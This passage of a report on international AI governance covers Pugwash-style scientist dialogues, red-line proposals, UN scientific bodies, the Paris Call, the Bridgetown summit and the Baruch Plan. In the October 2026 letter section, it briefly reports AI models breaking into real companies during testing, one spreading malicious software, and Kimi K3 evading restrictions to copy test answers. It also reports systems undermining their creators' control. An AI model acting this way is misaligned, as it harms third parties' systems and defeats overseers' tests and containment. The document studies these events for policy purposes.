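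The nuclear test ban negotiations are a good example of that role. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory to pick up underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea. It made verification easier, but inspection visits were still needed, and the governments could not agree on how many each would allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

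American participants also spent years persuading Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. The two governments limited such defences in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* that such contacts influenced Soviet policy. In his account, few people could reach the Soviet leaders, but once the leaders accepted an idea, they could carry it out quickly.

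Historians do not usually claim that Pugwash caused the treaties. The Cuban missile crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout pushed governments towards the test ban, and the scientists' influence is difficult to separate from those pressures. Soviet participants also needed official permission to attend. The conferences did not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 6,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1957 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

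The comparison supports Venice's proposal on verification better than it supports the hope that scientists can restrain a race. Many of the physicists at Pugwash advised the governments that owned the weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. The signatories included the head of Zhipu and an employee of Anthropic, so Gardels's description of the AI scientists as "disinterested" was not true of all of them. These commercial interests are a reason for some caution, but companies would have to carry out most of the rules, so it helps to know that some of their senior people find the rules acceptable.

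### The paper in Science

Many of the same people also co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", released as a preprint in October 2023. Science published it on 20 May 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), just before the governments' summit in Seoul, which followed the one at Bletchley. Its 25 authors included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and four scholars from Chinese institutions, among them Yao and Zhang. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was also an author, but died before the paper appeared in Science.

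"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. It called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, the same share as in the Ditchley Park statement.

The one-third target is hard to enforce, because much of the work that makes a chatbot safer also makes it a better product. A company could meet the target largely by relabelling what it already does. The paper also called for much better-funded regulators. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines.

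"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, proposed writing rules in advance that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability. Strict requirements would apply early if progress was fast, but not if it was slow. For exceptionally capable models, it called for governments to be ready to license development, restrict how far a system can act by itself in important roles, require security that could withstand hackers working for a state, and halt development if a model showed worrying abilities.

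This partly avoids the argument about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. A sceptic who thinks it is fifty years away can accept such a rule, because it would barely affect companies until then. It would also give slow legislatures time to debate the rule before an emergency. But someone has to measure the capability, and a company has little reason to look hard for a result that would stop its own work, so the rule would depend on testers the company does not control.

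Nearly all the paper's detailed requests are for national governments, which would register frontier systems, collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers, give outside auditors access to models and hold developers liable for harm. Internationally, the paper asks national regulators to help bring about agreements and partnerships so that countries do not race each other. It does not propose a treaty text or a new organisation. Four months later, the Venice signatories also asked for an international body.

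### Shanghai and London

Hinton, Yao and Russell took part in the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. More than 20 experts signed the statement, according to TMTPost. Sixteen months earlier, the signatories in Beijing had treated deception as something to prevent, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

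The signatories called for "global verifiable red lines", supported by an international body that would coordinate standards and verification. Inspectors could check whether a model can copy itself onto another computer, but a ban on gaining power "unduly" would need a more precise definition before anyone could verify compliance. The signatories also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards afterwards.

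The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, focused more narrowly on AI-enabled attacks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises a warning that people with minimal technical capacity would gain access to some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model above the threshold would undergo testing before release, and the developer might have to delay the release. They wanted a "legal compact" for this because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They also asked countries to coordinate mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which someone could use to make a virus.

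They cited controlled studies in which AI gave people substantial help in planning virology experiments, compared with using the internet alone. Such help comes close to crossing the Beijing line on weapons, which forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons, though planning an experiment is far from having a weapon.

The London signatories said the United States and China had a "particular responsibility" for coordination. Their declaration concerns attacks by criminals, terrorists and other people acting without a government's authority. This focus made coordination more realistic, because both governments want to keep such weapons from terrorists, whichever leads in AI. But it would leave both countries free to use AI for their own cyberattacks, whereas the Beijing red line made no exception for states.

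### A deadline of December 2026

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" already in operation. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, they included ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state. Two Chinese signatories of the Beijing statement, Ya-Qin Zhang and Huang Tiejun, also signed. So did senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the heads of those companies.

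The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not specify which lines governments should adopt. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, lists some of the organisers' examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance and having it impersonate people. The organisers suggested that a few countries could draft the lines, scientists could publish standards for checking them, and international forums could endorse them by 2026, with a binding treaty to follow.

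Leaving the choice open made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagreed about which dangers matter most. It also left governments to do most of the work in about fifteen months. Bonnie Docherty allowed the same amount of time for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject.

Governments are not going to meet the deadline. They have no general agreement on red lines for AI, and no body that could enforce one. Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the most obvious candidates for a red line, will run until 2028. The closest thing to a red line between the United States and China, the two main powers, predates the Global Call. In November 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they agreed that only humans would have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Neither can inspect the other's command systems to check. They could agree probably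 because neither gave up anything it wanted.

Transformer predicted, largely correctly, that American opposition would be the main obstacle. In its AI plan, the Trump administration complained that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies. In October 2026, NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported that the administration still opposed any binding rules that might slow innovation.

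### The letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter with a more limited request. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the cryptographer Ron Rivest signed it. Six days later, InfoCom counted 499 names on it.

They were responding to the attack on Hugging Face and several similar failures. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models broke into real companies, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and the software reached 15 systems before anyone removed it. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around its restrictions and copied test answers from a website.

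dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should initially disconnect them from outside networks, a precaution known as air gapping.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to agree on safe ways of giving such models more access, and to keep a record of containment failures.
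- Organisations should have to report every security incident involving such a failure to that body, which would eventually make the reports public.

Any company could adopt the first of these without waiting for a treaty, but it would be expensive. A model with no outside connection cannot serve customers online, so companies would have to hold back their most capable models until the standards existed. The other two are close to the incident reporting that the Venice signatories had proposed two years earlier, though incidents had occurred since then.

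Toby Walsh, who signed the letter, compared the body's work to air accident investigations, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries can share such reports without adopting the same regulations (Arab48, *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية*, 2026). This makes the proposal easier to accept than an inspectorate. But airlines report accidents because national laws require it, and the letter's signatories cannot force anyone to report.

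Yann LeCun did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he considers the incidents mainly engineering failures and not evidence of an existential risk. The signatories partly agreed, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports. The registry of failures they requested would be useful whether or not AI poses an existential risk, even if bad engineering had caused every incident.

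Governments have not created the body. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his counterparts from the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, about creating a board to evaluate models. But China is not in the G7, and the Kimi K3 case suggests that a board without China would miss some of the failures it is meant to record.

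### Can Chinese scientists speak for China?

The most common doubt about the dialogues is that the Chinese participants cannot commit their government. Yao, for example, cannot stop the Chinese army from building an AI system that copies itself, even if he agrees that no system should. A sceptic might add that the Chinese government has reasons to tolerate the meetings whatever it intends to do, because they make it look responsible and require little of it, and because rules that slow down frontier AI would slow American companies most.

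Neither the Chinese nor the Western signatories can commit their governments, and the American government has openly rejected the kind of binding rules that Bengio and Russell ask for. The Chinese signatories may even be better placed than the Western ones. Several work for universities and laboratories that depend on the state, and Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry. They would be unlikely to keep signing such statements if the authorities strongly objected.

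Supporters reply that the dialogues prepare for official talks, much as Pugwash did. In Beijing the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a release by the organisers. They also met officials in Shanghai. That week the Chinese government proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and issued an action plan with detailed safety proposals. But *Special Edition*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, said the plans for the organisation were vague and it was unclear how the government would carry out the action plan.

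None of this shows that the scientists changed Chinese policy. The organisers have an interest in reporting a warm welcome, and the government may have prepared its proposals independently. Encouraging remarks by Chinese leaders, such as those in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), weaken the claim that China would never negotiate, but they reveal little about what inspections it would accept.

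The reply is more convincing about technical preparation. If the two governments decide to negotiate, they will need tests that both trust and ways to check each other without revealing secrets, and these take years to develop. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Chinese, American and other scientists should work out together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before release. They could also find ways to check a model independently without exposing its weights. She accepts that verification cannot remove the politics. But scientists can start on much of this work without a decision by either government, as long as both let them share the results.

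## The United Nations, the Elders and the call for a scientific panel

Governments have refused or postponed most of what experts asked for, but they have set up an international scientific panel on AI. This was one of the experts' mildest requests, because a panel does not oblige any country or company to change what it does. Even so, it took nearly eight years from the first proposal to appoint its members, and the United States resisted the idea at the start and end of that period.

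### The French and Canadian proposal of 2018

In June 2018 Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, the leaders of France and Canada, called for an international study group on AI. In December their governments published a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, in which scientists, companies, governments and campaigners would work together on the responsible use of AI. Macron compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

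France and Canada wanted the rest of the G7 to join their panel. The first Trump administration resisted longest, because its officials thought the panel would be bureaucratic and could slow innovation. They changed their minds in May 2020, partly because they wanted democracies to offer an alternative to China's uses of AI. By then the two governments had turned the panel into the less ambitious Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union founded in June 2020.

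The partnership's experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They carried out useful projects, but nobody asked them to regularly assess the state of the science as a whole, which is the IPCC's main task. China was not a member. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI.

### A second attempt before Bletchley

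On 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) revived the comparison with the IPCC. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection. His co-authors included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the heads of two large American research institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and RAND.

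They wanted a panel to report regularly on what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and when they might reach particular milestones. It would begin purely as a fact-finding body and avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy. It would cover only safety and security, and leave other AI questions to other forums. Unlike the IPCC, which does no research of its own, the panel would help to produce measures of progress where no agreed ones existed.

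Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to be independent of commercial bias, but two of them ran AI companies. They also wanted it to protect companies' intellectual property, so that developers would be comfortable sharing detailed information. Both aims are sensible, but they conflict. If the panel bases a conclusion on confidential data, other scientists cannot check it, and a government that dislikes the conclusion can say the companies wrote it.

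### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies, for meteorology and the environment, founded the IPCC in 1988. It now has 195 member governments. At the start of each cycle, they commission the reports by agreeing on an outline, and they nominate scientists as authors. A bureau of elected scientists then selects the authors, who review published research, state how confident they are in each finding, and revise their drafts after comments from outside experts and governments. For the first part of the latest assessment, published in August 2021, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and addressed about 78,000 comments.

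Government delegates then meet to approve the summary line by line. Any delegation can object to a sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. In 2014 delegates could not agree on charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, so they removed the charts from the summary, but the data stayed in the full report. The procedure is slow and can make a summary blander, but a government cannot easily dismiss findings that its own delegates have approved. The first assessment came out in 1990, in time to inform the negotiations on the 1992 climate convention.

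### Would the model suit AI?

Speed is the obvious problem. The 2021 report could cover only papers that journals had accepted by the end of that January, and the synthesis of the whole assessment did not appear until March 2023. An AI panel on the same timetable would have published its account of GPT-3 in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Line-by-line approval would also let the American and Chinese governments object to any sentence about their own companies.

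A scientific panel on AI would have trouble getting evidence even on a faster timetable. Weather stations and satellites produce public records of the climate, and dozens of institutes run their own models and compare the results. In AI, a few companies hold most of the evidence that matters, such as how they trained a model, what it could do before they added safeguards, and what went wrong in internal use. A panel that reads only published work will know least about the newest systems, which governments most need to understand.

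Another objection is that AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, do not agree with each other. This is less serious than it sounds, because the IPCC also began before the evidence was complete. In 1990 it thought that scientists would probably need at least another decade to detect the human effect on temperature unequivocally. A panel can still help by recording which questions are open. But climate scientists already had a physical theory of how carbon dioxide warms the air, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts which abilities a larger model will have.

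Good assessments also do not ensure that governments act on them. According to the IPCC, the world emitted 54 per cent more greenhouse gases in 2019 than in 1990. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years could reasonably see a panel as a way of putting off decisions. The best answer is that governments need a common account of the facts to negotiate limits, and that without a panel they would depend on what AI companies tell them.

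### The Elders, Guterres and the Pope

The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, asked for much more than a panel. In May 2023 they urged countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency. They named the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as models.

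This call was one of the few to name a procedure for reaching a treaty. But the commission, a body of lawyers who prepare texts for the General Assembly, was an odd choice for an urgent problem because it can be slow. It drafted a statute for an international criminal court within a few years in the early 1990s, but its rules on the responsibility of states took more than four decades.

The Elders' next call, in February 2024, was less specific. They and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to world leaders about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Signatories included the businessman Richard Branson, the former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and a grandson of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The letter asked leaders for specific action on the first three threats, such as concluding a pandemic treaty and restarting nuclear arms talks, but on AI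 it asked them only to begin building global governance.

The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a later joint appeal by five members of the group and 11 others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, called for "a more inclusive global dialogue on AI governance". It no longer asked for an agency or a treaty. It gave as much space to surveillance, discrimination and data centres' water use as to weapons, and argued that AI safety should include AI's social and economic effects. This broader definition attracted people with little interest in superintelligence but made the request harder to turn into a rule.

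In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but pointed out that only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council, at its first meeting on AI, that the IAEA, the aviation body ICAO and the IPCC were all possible models. Agencies based on these models would do very different jobs. In October he appointed an advisory body to work out which functions were needed.

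Pope Francis used his World Day of Peace message in December 2023 to urge governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". A treaty that broad would be harder to negotiate than one on frontier models, and he did not say what it should prohibit or who should check compliance. He also asked that the poor and powerless be heard when governments discussed regulation, which most of the scientists' calls had not mentioned.

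### The advisory body's seven recommendations

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had 39 members from governments, companies and universities. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish official, chaired it. At Bletchley, Guterres called the new body "truly universal, with representation from all parts of the world", according to UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024 with seven recommendations:

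1. A scientific panel would publish a yearly assessment of AI, as well as shorter reports when a new risk appeared.
2. Governments and others would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue.
3. Standards organisations, companies and governments would use an exchange to compare technical standards and fill the gaps.
4. A network of training centres would help officials and researchers in countries with little AI expertise.
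5. A global fund would pay for computing power, data and training where these were scarce.
6. A data framework would set common principles for the data that developers use to train AI, partly so that local developers could obtain it.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the rest.

None of the seven recommendations would limit what a developer may build. The members considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided not to recommend one yet. They thought governments might need one if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. For the time being, they preferred light arrangements that governments could set up quickly and connect to existing organisations, and wanted a shared understanding of the risks before anyone tried to enforce rules.

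The advice was politically realistic, since governments were very unlikely to agree on an agency in 2024. But the members did not say how serious the risks would have to become to justify one, or who would decide. The IAEA took more than three years to set up, so if governments start negotiating only once the danger is clear, they may well have no agency when they need it.

Guterres endorsed the whole list. In remarks that the United Nations published, he called it a blueprint for an international structure and urged governments to be bold at the Summit of the Future that week.

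A few days later, on 26 September, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* reports that Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, sponsored it, and that people from Alibaba, IBM and the Center for AI Safety signed. The declaration's ten points are mostly commitments for researchers, such as cooperating across cultures, assessing risks openly and developing AI responsibly. The signatories did not ask governments for a treaty or an agency.

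Manyika, Artigas and Nelson sat on the advisory body and signed the declaration. Bremmer also sat on the advisory body and had co-written the 2023 panel proposal. Because of this overlap, the three texts provide less independent support for a panel than they seem to.

### What governments set up

Two sets of scientists now report to governments on AI, and diplomats have a yearly meeting at which to discuss their findings.

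| Body | Who created it | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at Bletchley, November 2023 | Reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Recommend policies or make companies disclose evidence |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Assesses research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI every year | Prescribe policies, study military AI or inspect developers |
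| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together once a year | Adopt binding rules or deal with military AI |

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the British government provides its staff. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries nominated people to advise them, but the writers decide what goes in, so governments do not approve the text line by line.

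This makes the report much faster than an IPCC assessment, though it can still be out of date by the time it is published. Work on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than its predecessors on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. His team has since published short updates between the yearly reports. But because the report skips government approval, nobody has committed to accepting its findings, and the United States did not back the 2026 report.

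The UN panel took longer to set up. Governments promised it in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. Members serve for three years as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. Like Bengio's team, they depend on published research and on what companies choose to show them.

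Their subject is also much wider than the one Suleyman and colleagues had in mind. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". But Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, highlighted the preliminary report's evidence on human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had suggested that a panel should monitor AI's effects on society. A panel that covers so much is useful to more governments, but its 40 part-time members will struggle to examine any one danger as closely as a body devoted to safety could.

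The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In his opening speech, Guterres said the panel would provide the evidence and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction". The Dialogue had little means of doing so, because its participants met for two days and had no power to decide anything. The advisory body had recommended two meetings a year, but governments agreed to one.

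### The countries that earlier calls left out

The UN's clear advantage over the other forums is that every country belongs to it. The advisory body compared seven prominent international initiatives on AI outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Only the seven members of the G7 had taken part in all of them, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had taken part in none.

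The experts' own calls were no more representative. All seven people who proposed the 2023 safety panel were American or British. Going by their affiliations, none of the scientists who signed the statements at Ditchley Park and Venice worked in Africa, Latin America or India. Yet many of their proposals would affect those regions directly. A country that failed certification could lose access to chips or foreign markets under rules it had no part in writing.

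Officials from poorer countries often worry that they will not get AI at all, whereas most of the calls focus on its dangers. The advisory body found that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country. A government with no AI developers of its own has little to gain from a limit on training unless it believes the danger is real, and it may suspect that rich countries want to keep the technology to themselves.

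The UN first responded by giving more countries a place in the discussion. The 40 members of its panel come from every region, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant meetings devoted to AI governance. The statement cannot be literally true, because all UN members had a part in the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and nearly all belong to UNESCO, which has its own recommendation on AI ethics. The number is still striking, and close to the 118 that the advisory body had counted.

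The UN also offered practical help through a training network. By mid-July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it, Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports, and by November the network had 27 centres. Guterres has also proposed a global fund. Its target is about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing declaration of a UN summit in Barbados in November names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

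$3 billion divided equally among the 118 excluded countries would be about $25 million each. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 800 H100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. A country could use the chips to run existing models and test them in its own languages, but not to train a frontier model. The money would therefore reduce inequality in testing and using AI much more than in making it.

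### The Paris Call

Governments tried again to bring AI companies into an international agreement on 9 November 2026, when Macron gathered about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers in Paris and online. Nine governments signed the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

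Governments, researchers and developers committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and to publishing the results in a standard format unless they were too sensitive. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain a way of shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". Governments promised whistleblowers a safe channel for reporting serious risks. All of them agreed to share information about serious incidents, and to explore whether they needed a new mechanism for doing so.

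The shutdown promise covers models before release, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly exempts, but it cannot be applied to downloaded copies of open models. Developers also promised to follow their national authorities' safety standards, which means little in countries that have none, and to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

CeSIA, a French organisation for AI safety, complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. In this respect it is weaker than the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each of those companies promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The Paris signatories did not promise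 to stop at any level of risk.

The French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to combine companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This overstates its novelty, given the Seoul commitments. The more important difference is that Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu joined in Seoul but did not sign in Paris. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but neither the US nor China signed.

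Two weeks later Macron said that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they could sell in a market. This requirement, so far only Macron's suggestion, would give the declaration real force, especially if the European Union adopted it. It resembles the trade conditions that Robert Trager and his colleagues proposed in 2023.

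### Guterres's request at Bridgetown

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. There he called on governments to create a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models.

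Reports differ on how quickly Guterres wanted the framework. allAfrica quotes him as asking governments to "begin discussions", but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he urged them to develop it within a year. *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, quotes him asking for it to be ready in the coming year, with credible independent oversight. He seems to have wanted governments to start talks at once and finish them by late 2027.

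Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, described the framework as a structure within which countries could build their own AI safety systems, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres told the summit he was not assuming a one-size-fits-all model. He wanted countries to use common terms, make their assessments comparable and learn from each other's accidents. This differs greatly from the agency he had favoured in 2023. It is unclear who would carry out the independent oversight, since national bodies would do most of the work and few countries have one that can test a frontier model.

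A year is short by UN standards. Governments needed 17 months to go from promising a scientific panel to appointing its members, and a panel is simpler to agree on. But they could write a voluntary framework fairly quickly by drawing on the Paris Call and the work of existing safety institutes. The likely danger is a text that meets the deadline but is too general to change what any developer does.

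Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. An interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

Such a switch would protect Barbados against a faulty system that its own hospitals or ministries had bought. It would do little against an agent attacking a bank from a data centre abroad, and the demand for compensation matters more in that case. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and could hardly impose either condition unless other countries insisted on the same terms, because a company could stop selling there.

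Many governments would also struggle to respond to an attack. Gill cited figures from the *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Participants at Bridgetown proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips, and called for more investment in AI in the global South. A new brief from the UN panel recommends that countries test models in their own languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a Caribbean creole.

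Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm promises of money. It found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the framework, although the organisers had expected an American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Guterres, who asked for the framework, leaves office at the end of December 2026. He said he would advise his successor to give particular attention to controlling AI.

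## The 1946 Baruch Plan as a model, and the demand for democratic control

The framework that Guterres asked for at Bridgetown would leave each government in charge of the AI within its own borders. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 when it was the only country with atomic bombs, was far more radical. Every country would have handed its dangerous nuclear work to one international authority, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The plan was never adopted, but it is still the boldest precedent for international control of AI, and a coalition of campaign groups has used its name since 2024.

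### An owner instead of an inspector

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the control of atomic energy. Most of the ideas came from five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their work led to the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

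The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. They wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium and thorium mine in the world and run every plant whose product could go into a bomb. Countries could still build power stations and do harmless research under licence. Cheating would be easier to recognise because it would be a violation for anyone but the authority to run a dangerous plant, so inspectors would not have to guess what a government meant to do with one.

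The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff would recognise a new threat. Its plants would be spread over many countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. The 2023 proposal for MAGIC, an AI consortium, favoured a single site, which would leave the host country with the whole laboratory if the members fell out.

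Two of the consultants' technical assumptions were wrong. They thought uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that nobody could hope to control all the mines (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). They also thought the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which is impossible. Plans to govern AI through chips similarly depend on an input staying scarce, and better algorithms could undermine them by reducing the number of chips needed, much as new mines would have undermined Lilienthal's plan.

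### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They write that Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch chose friends who knew little about atomic matters as his advisers.

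Baruch kept the authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was a system of punishment, with fixed penalties and no veto in atomic matters for the five permanent members of the Security Council, so that none of them could protect itself or an ally. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had deliberately not mentioned enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

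In his speech of 14 June, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. With AI there may be no such warning, so even swift punishment might come too late.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does dangerous work | The authority, which also owns all mines | The authority, with more left to private companies under inspection | Each state, but nobody may make or keep atomic weapons |
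| Punishment | Not mentioned | Fixed penalties without a veto | Left to each country's own laws, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Disposed of once the control system works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

### The Soviet answer and the vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the proposal in the last column. He reversed the American order, so that countries would first ban and destroy the weapons and only then discuss how to check that everyone had complied. The Americans could not accept this, because they would have given up their bombs with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

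Neither side changed its position in the next six months. On 30 December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Everyone understood that the plan would fail because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

### Why it failed

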